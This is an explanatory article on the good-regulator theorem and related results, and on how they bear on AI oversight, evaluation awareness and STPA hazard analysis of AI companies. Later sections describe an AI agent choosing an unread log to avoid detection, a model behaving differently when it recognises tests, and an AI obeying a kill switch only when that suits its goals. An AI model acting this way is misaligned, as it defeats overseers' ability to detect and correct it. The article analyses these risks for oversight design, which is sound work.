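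One bit of information can improve control by more than one bit over what blind control achieves in the same situation. The bound allows this because it uses the most that blind control could achieve from any starting point. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in mode A or mode B, and its dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, for a total of 4 bits of entropy. Button A resets the dial only in mode A, and button B only in mode B. A controller that presses one button blindly resets the dial half the time, which lowers the entropy by 1.5 bits. A controller that knows the mode always resets the dial, which lowers the entropy by 3 bits. One bit of information has therefore improved control by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, because blind control could remove 3 bits if the machine were always in mode A. A password has the same effect on a larger scale, since a few characters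 can give someone full control of an account they otherwise couldn't access.

Some plants become less predictable on their own. In a chaotic system, each step stretches a small range of possible states by an average factor of 2^λ. If every available action stretches the range at least this much, a controller that doesn't observe the state cannot stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd showed that to stop the growth, a controller needs at least λ bits of information about the state at every step. If the range doubles at each step, that is 1 bit per step.

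The original bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar results for repeated actions on physical systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

The bound is an upper limit, so a controller can have plenty of information and fail to use it. The information is also only about the plant's present state. The lamp's controller needs information about whether the lamp is on, but it contains no model of what the switch does, because its designer has already taken that into account.

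### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues use a richer idea of a model, in which an agent has beliefs about its environment and revises them as evidence arrives. Their theorem covers agents that see only part of the environment and agents that regulate themselves, as an animal regulates its body temperature.

For example, suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room between 18 and 21°C. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each change, a sensor reports only whether the room is at 20°C or above. If it is, the thermostat turns the heater off for the next step. Otherwise, it turns the heater on.

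The room will stay in that range forever if it starts at 18, 19 or 20°C with the heater on, or at 19, 20 or 21°C with the heater off. These starting points form what Virgo and colleagues call a regulating set, in which every combination of temperature and heater state is acceptable and leads to another in the set.

An observer can read this set as a list of beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20°C, and when it is off, 19, 20 or 21°C. These beliefs change much as a careful person's would. Someone who knew that the room was between 18 and 20°C with the heater on would expect 19 to 21°C at the next step. If the sensor then showed at least 20°C, they would conclude that the temperature was 20 or 21°C. The thermostat's new belief also includes 19°C, so it has in effect forgotten something. The definition permits this, but it requires a belief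 to include every temperature that the evidence allows.

The theorem is that an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits indefinitely if and only if an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met. The proof is short because these beliefs are the regulating set, sorted by the agent's internal state. They update consistently if and only if every combination in the set leads to another in the set.

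The beliefs attributed to the thermostat depend partly on the observer's choices. The thermostat also has a smaller regulating set, in which the room alternates between 19°C with the heater on and 20°C with it off. An observer who chooses this set will describe the same thermostat as certain of the temperature at every step. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and in their view the observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what the agent is trying to do.

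The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however complicated the building. Virgo and colleagues say trivial models like this explain why many artificial creatures seem to perform tasks without a model. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

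Their version of the slogan therefore holds for every successful regulator, but it does not rule out any design. The theorem also assumes a deterministic world and requires the regulator to succeed at every future step. They note that it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems.

### Shortest descriptions instead of probabilities

Entropy requires a probability distribution, which may not exist for a regulator observed only once. Ruffini replaces entropy with a record's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the record. A thousand temperature readings of exactly 20°C have low complexity, because a short program can print "20" a thousand times. If the readings have no pattern, the shortest program is about as long as the record.

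Ruffini counts a regulator as good if switching it on makes the record simpler. Δ is the record's complexity with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. An on/off thermostat can meet this standard but not that of the internal model principle.

The regulator R contains a model of its world W, in Ruffini's sense, if a program that describes both is shorter than two separate programs:

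M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) > 0

To connect this with success, Ruffini assumes that each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial probability. Given the observed record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is then at most

C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If the gap is 30 bits and the world and regulator share only 10, the probability is at most about C in a million.

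This bound doesn't support Ruffini's conclusion that a regulator with a large gap is very unlikely to share little information with its world, because it applies to each combination of world and regulator separately, and there may be a huge number of combinations. Suppose a radio plays one of about a billion noisy recordings, each of which takes 30 bits to describe, and a regulator always presses mute. The gap is about 30 bits, but the regulator shares no information with the recording. The bound gives each combination of a recording and this regulator a probability of at most about C in a billion, but the billion combinations together can still be quite likely.

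The Touchette–Lloyd bound avoids this problem by first subtracting what blind control can achieve, and always pressing the mute button is blind control. Ruffini compares the regulator only with no regulator. He suggests testing trivial and random regulators as a check in experiments, which could expose a case like the radio.

Nobody can calculate K in general, since no algorithm finds the shortest program for every record. Ruffini proposes using ordinary compression software on the records with the regulator on and off. This makes the test practical, but the size of each compressed file is only an upper limit on the record's true complexity, so the difference between the two sizes may be too large or too small.

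### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. They argue that such an agent must have an internal model of its world, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal one.

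The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′|s,a). The agent can see the state and eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is a list of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on their errors. The earlier objection that a policy is not a model still holds for an agent with a single goal, but this agent has a policy for every goal it might receive.

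Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent can be imperfect. A failure rate of δ means that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 73% of the time, and an investigator wants to recover this figure. The investigator offers the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

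- Press button A first, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most k times.
- Press button B first, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to commit itself with its first action. The investigator repeats the question for different values of k and records only which button the robot presses.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
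|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% | B |
| 6 | 27% | 73% | B |
| 7 | 53% | 47% | A |
| 8 | 80% | 20% | A |

A perfect robot switches from B to A at k = 7, so the investigator estimates the probability as 7/10. With 100 pushes it would switch at 73, giving an estimate of 0.73. If the robot's failure rate is 20%, it might still press B at k = 7, because the two chances are close there. But it has to press A at k = 8, so the estimate from ten pushes is either 0.7 or 0.8.

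Richens and colleagues prove that, if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21 and a hundred to a depth of 201, because the robot must also return to the door for each push. For the robot with a 20% failure rate, the limit is about 0.16 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.016 at depth 2,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have accurate information if that rate still holds when its goals are long enough.

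The limit is much less useful for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing some outcome, the permitted error at depth 201 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the outcome is possible, which is a serious gap if the outcome is a disaster.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door, and the goal is to have it open at the next step. Pressing either button is optimal whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Such an agent's choices can show which action is better, but not how likely any action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is perfect, no procedure can use its choices to put any limit on these probabilities.

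### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each level. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for goals of different maximum depths.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
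|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's limit on the procedure's error didn't apply. But the average error was still small for agents that did well on average.

The test was also easy because the researchers had built the agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model have one. The agents' mistakes probably also explain why goals deeper than 50 helped so little. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the procedure recovers that model even if it is wrong.

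### What the theorem leaves open

The result concerns what someone could work out from an agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent stores the probabilities in any recognisable form or uses them to plan. The investigator's goals also test the agent's probabilities almost directly. They are bets, and someone who always chooses the better of two bets on a door reveals how often they expect it to open. The theorem is most informative about agents that can already handle such goals, and the procedure would be very slow in a world with more than a few states.

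The agent must also choose well before it has tried anything. An agent that succeeds only by experimenting after it receives a goal could start with very little information. Richens and colleagues expect real agents to need some such learning wherever the world is too complicated to model in advance.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes shows that an agent that can act at random must still learn about its world if its failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices carry no information about the world.

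Cifuentes also simplifies the investigator's questions by replacing counts of openings with a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the door opens 73% of the time, four openings in a row have a probability of 28%, one failure has a probability of 27%, and five openings in a row have a probability of 21%. A perfect robot therefore prefers four openings to one failure, but prefers one failure to five openings. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.72 and 0.76. As the runs get longer, the error shrinks faster than in the original procedure.

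The other assumption is that the agent can see the state of its world. Cifuentes finds that the probabilities are still recoverable when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice. Because the goals have no deadline, it can then wander at random until it happens to have made enough attempts, though it may not be able to tell that it has achieved the goal.

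This depends on defining goals by the true state. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that the result for hidden states might also fail if the agent had to balance success against speed. This is a significant limitation because most real tasks have a deadline or a penalty for delay.

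### Four meanings of "having a model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, with uses ranging from simulators to programs that generate video. The definitions used in the theorems vary just as much. The table applies each theorem to an ordinary on/off thermostat.

| Result | What "having a model" means | The thermostat's model |
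|---|---|---|
| Touchette and Lloyd | Stored information about the plant's present state | At most 1 bit, for "too cold" or "warm enough" |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to the agent | A range of temperatures for each setting of the heater |
| Ruffini | A shorter joint description of regulator and world | Some regularities of the room and the weather |
| Richens and colleagues | Probabilities that someone can recover from its choices | None, because nobody can give it a variety of goals |

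Only the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires an agent to carry information about what each action would lead to, which is what most people mean by a world model. It also assumes the most capable agent. The thermostat regulates its room well, but the theorem does not apply to it, so good regulation of one quantity is not evidence of a model in this sense. Like Wentworth's repair, the theorem depends on the agent handling a variety of tasks.

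*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* calls the 1970 theorem's premises unrealistic for neural networks. The result by Richens and colleagues partly answers this complaint because it allows frequent failure. But their proof still requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal the investigator uses, and nobody has shown that a large language model meets such a limit in any realistic environment.

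Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate model of its world could plan badly and fail at many goals. Their procedure, which relies on the agent's choices, might then miss what the agent has learned. Examining the network's internal activity could still reveal that knowledge.

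## 2017–2026: what the good-regulator idea has been used to argue about AI oversight

Writers on AI oversight have used the good-regulator theorem to argue that a capable AI will contain a model of the people overseeing it, that those people need a model of the AI, and that public authorities need a model of the AI industry. The 1970 theorem proves none of these claims, though newer results support a limited version of the first. Overseers need to tell apart the cases they should treat differently, but that usually requires much less than a model of the whole AI.

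### Will a capable AI model its overseers?

Even a constant response can count as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition, so we can't infer anything about what an AI knows from their theorem. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues doesn't establish what an AI knows either, because the beliefs it attributes to a system depend partly on the observer's choices.

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the environment that a capable agent must encode information about can include people. Suppose a human reviewer approves 90% of an AI's code changes if they come with tests, and 40% if they don't. An agent that does well at long sequences of goals involving this reviewer must encode roughly those approval rates. If it is good only at goals that don't depend on the reviewer, the theorem does not require it to know that the reviewer exists.

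The theorem is weak on rare events, so if the company audits only one change in a thousand, an agent might meet the theorem's standard without having learned that audits happen. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, but a reviewer who catches an agent cheating will probably become stricter.

### Is an evaluation a regulator?

The claim that overseers need a model of the AI often appears without an argument. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, cites Ashby's law, the good-regulator theorem and Beer's management theory, and treats them as applying directly to the oversight of agents. It borrows Beer's idea of an alarm signal that bypasses the management hierarchy and goes to whoever is accountable. The alarm is a sensible design, but it doesn't depend on the good-regulator theorem.

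*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that an evaluator's model of a task has to grow as the task becomes more complex. The post treats the evaluator as a regulator that tries to produce the outcome "pass" when the AI and its environment together have some desired property, and "fail" when they don't. A test of two-digit arithmetic needs only an answer key, but a test of whether an AI can fix a bug in real software needs a codebase and developer tools, which amount to a partial model of a programmer's environment. For physical tasks, the evaluator's model approaches a full simulation.

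People often want to know about the AI itself, such as whether it is honest. A test for this has to include assumptions about how the AI stores beliefs and acts on them. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that uses leading questions, assumes that a model with false beliefs will report them. The post argues that, in the limit, the evaluator needs a partial model of the agent, inferred from its actions. Inferring this model raises many of the same difficulties as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. If that research found clear internal signs of dishonesty, evaluators could look for them directly.

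The argument is plausible, but its main step does not follow from the good-regulator theorem. The theorem assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system. If that state is whether the AI is honest, the evaluator is assumed to know the answer already, and the theorem shows only that the verdict will depend on it consistently. Low entropy is also the wrong measure of success, because an evaluator that passes every AI has perfectly predictable outcomes.

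In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a report on what records of AI agents can prove, Janssen (2026) also notes that the theorem applies only to a supervisor that senses, decides and can affect what happens next. It therefore does not apply to an evaluator who only publishes a score, though it might apply to a company that withholds a model because of that score.

A reply to the LessWrong post questioned whether the validity of evaluations was related to the theorem. The commenter argued that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science, and that the solution is to measure simple things and validate them extensively. If psychologists suspect that people lied only because an experiment seemed to call for it, they can run more experiments. Evaluators can similarly vary the prompt and the setting, or add incentives that would change the AI's behaviour if it were deceiving on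 purpose. The commenter expected many tests of an AI's inclinations to fail such checks, which would force evaluators to weaken their claims.

The reply is right about the theorem, but evaluators still have to make some assumptions about the AI, because they must guess what its behaviour depends on before they can decide what to vary.

### What an overseer has to tell apart

How much an overseer must know depends on the task. Suppose an AI agent can take 1,000 kinds of action, all equally likely, and ten of them send customer data outside the company. The table shows how much information the overseer needs about each action.

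| Task | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Predict exactly what the agent will do | 9.97 bits |
| Block the ten harmful kinds and allow the rest | 0.08 bits |
| Prevent leaks, even if the agent does no useful work | 0 bits |

If ten of an agent's 1,000 possible kinds of action are harmful, an overseer can prevent harm by blocking everything, which requires no information about the agent's choices. An overseer who also wants the agent to be useful has to distinguish the ten harmful kinds from the other 990, but can treat all 990 alike.

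Even a small amount of information can be hard to get. Suppose the log records 40 kinds of action, including all ten harmful ones, as "upload". The overseer must then either block the 30 harmless kinds too or let some leaks through. A cleverer overseer with the same log would face the same choice. A log that also recorded what each file contains would help.

Janssen makes a similar point about legal evidence. In one scenario, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. There is a breach only if information from the documents reaches the trading desk. Proving a breach requires a record of where the message's content came from and which sources were confidential. The overseer doesn't need to know how either agent reasons. But the trail can be lost, for example if a summary omits its sources or a person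 copies information from one screen to another.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what language models need to see when they judge other models' answers. They interpret Conant and Ashby's function h as a way of grouping situations, in which a judge may treat two alike only if they deserve the same verdict. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved a passage that gave a price range per square foot, but answered that the cost could not be determined. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the retrieved passages, it caught the error.

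On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge did not make up for the missing documents. With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

An overseer can also be much simpler than the system it checks. Kumar and his co-authors built a checker around a small model that only determines whether one statement follows from another. When given the source, the checker found slightly more errors than a language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms, but it was little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source.

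A badly informed judge can do harm if a system acts on its reports. In an experiment on following instructions, feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise its answer raised it to 87%.

These experiments are better evidence for giving judges the right information than for the cybernetic theory that motivated the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the standard set in advance, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The judges also needed the material that the answers were supposed to respect, rather than a model of the AI that had written them.

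An overseer needs to know more about the AI itself when waiting for it to act would be too late, or when a test has to show how it will behave elsewhere. For example, if an agent could leak data faster than anyone could block it, the overseer would have to judge in advance whether it was likely to try. Such delays and missing observations are a good reason to study models' internals, and this reason doesn't depend on the theorem. Even then, the overseer needs to answer a particular question, not predict everything the AI will do.

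### Public authorities and the AI industry

In a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader researching EU regulation tried to apply the theorem to it as an exercise. The regulator, R, was the European Commission, its AI Office and related bodies. The system, S, was all AI development that affects Europe, including development outside Europe. The outcome, Z, was the effect of AI on society, markets and the distribution of risk.

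The attempt fails on the assumption that the regulator (R) has perfect knowledge of the system (S). The commenter wrote that the authorities rely partly on companies' self-assessments and opaque disclosures, that laws take years to draft while breakthroughs happen monthly, and that politics and lobbying filter what the authorities learn. The commenter concluded that the authorities would probably always fail to be "good" in Conant and Ashby's sense unless they could approximate S more closely.

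The description of the authorities' information is fair, but a false premise means only that the theorem doesn't apply, not that the authorities will regulate badly. Harwood's later version allows for incomplete evidence and compares regulators that have the same evidence, so an authority could meet the theorem's standard while knowing little. The law with the most predictable effects, which might be a total ban on AI, isn't necessarily the best one.

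An authority can also prevent a particular harm without modelling the whole industry. To keep a dangerous product off the market, it has to recognise that product, and it can require the seller to provide much of the evidence. The commenter's suggestions included stress tests and regular revision of the rules as AI changes. These are useful whether or not the theorem applies, because they help an authority observe more and respond sooner.

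Janssen argues from Ashby's law that a one-off audit can't be sufficient oversight for agents that continually choose new actions, but describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. The problem seems to be timing more than variety, since even an auditor with a thousand possible responses could use them on only one occasion.

### The ethical regulator theorem

Mick Ashby used the good-regulator theorem more ambitiously in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2017). He observed that a regulator can be good at regulating without being ethical, and proposed nine requisites that he claimed were necessary and sufficient for it to be both. He meant them to apply to people and institutions as well as machines. The table follows the order in the paper's 2020 journal version.

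| Requisite | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals with clear priorities | Stipulated |
| Truth | Reliable information about the past and present | Stipulated |
| Variety | A range of actions as rich as the range of disturbances | Law of requisite variety |
| Predictability | A model accurate enough to rank actions by their effects | Good-regulator theorem |
| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best action | Stipulated |
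| Influence | A way for actions to affect the system | Stipulated |
| Ethics | Rules with clear priorities | Stipulated |
| Integrity | Protection of every part, including against tampering | Stipulated |
| Transparency | The ability to prove afterwards that it acted ethically | Stipulated |

A regulator can be effective without ethics, integrity or transparency. The journal version expresses effectiveness as the product of the other six requirements, each scored from 0 to 1, so a regulator with almost no influence is ineffective however intelligent it is, although the paper also states that nobody can calculate meaningful values for the scores.

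Mick Ashby found the additional requisites by asking how someone could subvert systems as varied as autonomous cars, cash machines, juries and corrupt politicians. He described the analysis as exploratory and unstructured. This is a reasonable way to draw up a checklist, but it can't show that the list is complete, since the next example might reveal another weakness.

The two requisites based on earlier theorems rely on overstated versions of those theorems. In these versions, a regulator always needs as many responses as there are disturbances, and it always needs a model that predicts what its actions will do.

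The journal version's claim that the nine properties guarantee ethical behaviour is also doubtful. The 2017 paper acknowledges that an "ethically adequate" system will sometimes break its rules, for example because it mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. Transparency does not seem strictly necessary, because a system can behave well without keeping records that prove it.

"Ethical" here means obeying the rules of a particular society. In the 2017 paper, Mick Ashby proposed that a central authority run by humans should issue these rules as software modules, which a self-driving car could switch when it crossed a border. He acknowledged that the theorem can't guarantee that the rules themselves are ethical, and in the journal version he accepted that a law-abiding machine might obey laws like those of Nazi Germany. Lawmakers would therefore have to deal with Wiener's concern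 about putting the right purpose into a machine.

The list covers a danger that the 1970 theorem leaves out, which is that someone could interfere with the regulator. The truth requisite covers manipulation of what the regulator perceives, and the integrity requisite covers resistance to tampering. When people oversee an AI, the AI itself might manipulate what they perceive or tamper with the oversight.

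### When the AI models its overseers

The 1970 theorem assumes that the probabilities of the system's states do not depend on the regulator, just as the weather does not depend on whether someone installs a thermostat. But an AI that knows about its overseers may behave differently because of them, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Choosing at random can help an overseer when the AI can work out the overseer's rule. Suppose an agent does something forbidden every day and the evidence appears in one of two logs, but the overseer has time to read only one. If the agent uses log 1 on 60% of days regardless of what the overseer does, the overseer should always read log 1, which catches the agent 60% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose a log would catch it only 50% of the time. But if the agent can work out that the overseer always reads log 1, it will use log 2 and never be caught,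 whereas an overseer who tosses a coin will still catch it half the time.

The same problem affects tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of the cases it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies nine tests out of ten, evaluators will find a violation rate of about 1%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 will make that estimate more precise, but the rate after release will still be 10% if the model never classifies real use as a test.

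Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model's behaviour were fully invariant, evaluators could trust their results even if it recognised every test.

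According to the post, Anthropic examined internal signals from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

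To measure that effect, evaluators need cases in which the AI does not suspect a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, only about 40 of 1,000 cases will qualify, and those may differ from the rest in other ways too. Evaluators can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or look inside the AI for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. The second approach does require the overseer to have a partial model of the AI, including what the AI believes about the overseer. Harwood's and Wentworth's versions of the theorem do not show how accurate that model must be, because they too assume that the probabilities stay the same whatever rule the regulator adopts.

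## 2004–2026: accidents, companies and laws analysed as control loops

Engineers who study accidents have long assumed that controllers act on a model of the system they control, and they look for ways that model can be wrong. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the most influential of these engineers, and safety researchers have recently applied her methods to AI companies.

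### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that after any fault, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

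Every part worked as specified, including the software, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The design lacked a rule that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Leveson suggested having the software always open the water valve first. Since a little water was flowing during the accident, the rule would also have to specify a minimum flow.

Leveson calls such rules safety constraints. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when a system's controls fail to enforce these constraints. A broken part is only one possible cause of that failure. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it does in the system.

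Leveson takes four conditions for control from Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system it controls, a way to find out that system's state, and a model of the system. She also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem for the last condition, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Her analysis of accidents needs only the weaker claim that operators and software act on an estimate of the system's state, which she calls their process model. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved.

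A process model can also become wrong because the plant changes. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical works in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst, and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. They and the designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

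The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, even though the safety equipment worked as designed.

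Leveson traces the causes well beyond the control room. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, but the hazard analysts at Moerdijk still worked from the old belief. During annual inspections, the Dutch authorities mainly checked that the company had the right documents. A STAMP diagram therefore runs from valves and operators up through managers and inspectors to the legislature. Each level sets constraints for the one below and relies on reports from it. These loops can be slow. A technical standard, for example, may take years to change. Leveson notes that organisations often deal with such delays by giving more authority to lower levels, which get information sooner.

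### Four kinds of unsafe control action

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same ideas to look for possible causes of accidents before they happen. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, list the control actions that could cause a hazard, and work out why a controller might take each one.

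Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic braking system.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The system does not brake after landing |
| The controller provides it when it is dangerous | The system brakes during a normal take-off |
| The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system starts braking too long after touchdown |
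| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Braking is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, so analysts have to state the context each time. They also cannot assume that whoever receives a command will obey it. The handbook distinguishes control from obedience and notes that a pilot may have good reason to disobey air traffic control.

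The best evidence that Leveson offers for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser factory. Before the factory opened, experts analysed part of it with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations such as a lack of flow in a pipe. They recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the original design and found the causes with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one factory, and Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons.

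### An illustration: whether to release a model

The following short STPA covers an invented AI company. The loss to prevent is harm to people from the use of its models. The hazard is that the public can use a model that has a dangerous ability and no effective safeguard.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Sets rules for the company, orders it to withdraw a model | Incident reports, published safety documents |
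| Release committee | Holds a model back, approves it, withdraws it | Evaluators' reports, summaries from monitoring |
| Engineers | Train the model, add safeguards | Test scores, error logs |
| Monitoring staff | Block outputs, suspend accounts | Conversations that software has flagged |

The committee's decision to hold a model back can be unsafe in all four ways.

| Kind | Failure |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The committee approves a model that can plan an attack on a water supply |
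| Provided when dangerous | The committee holds back an update that repairs a serious flaw, so the public keeps using the flawed version |
| Too late | The committee orders the hold after the company has published the model's weights, which anyone can copy |
| Stopped too soon | The committee lifts the hold once a new safeguard passes a basic test, before testers have tried to get around it |

The last step is to ask how each failure could happen. Suppose evaluators test the model on 1 March and correctly report that it cannot plan such an attack. The engineers train it for three more weeks, during which it gains the ability. On 25 March the committee reads the report and approves the release. The committee's process model was out of date, like the belief about the catalyst at Moerdijk. The company could prevent this with a rule that a report covers only the exact version tested.

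Other causes need other remedies. If the model hid the ability because it recognised the test, testing the latest version would not help. If the committee knew about the danger but only the chief executive could stop a release, better tests would not help either.

STPA does not give the probability of any of these failures or determine how dangerous a model has to be before the committee should hold it back. Someone still has to choose that limit, as someone has to choose a thermostat's set point.

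### What analysts have found at AI companies

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) interpreted seven lessons from Leveson's work for AI. The central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software. Later researchers applied STPA to specific cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a scenario from a published safety argument for containing an untrusted AI, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

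In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list ways people could lose control of an AI system in operation. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system can act much faster than its human controllers. In one scenario, the AI obeys a kill switch only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals, while the people in charge assume that it shares theirs.

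Barrett and colleagues' list covers a simple loop in which people control one system, but leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. They also leave open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that even if such a system were uncontrollable, the analysis could still help by showing its designers that they should not build it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It examines a generic AI company whose own staff use an AI agent to write and run code. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company's controls from laws and documents published by leading developers. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

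The published documents describe many technical controls, such as restricted access and automated monitoring, but are much less clear about who is responsible for them. Four control actions, including incident reporting and pausing or restricting a system, have no named controller. The documents name a controller that can expand a deployment but none that can scale it back. They also do not identify who writes the policies that the technical controls enforce. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately, so the finding covers only what outsiders can check.

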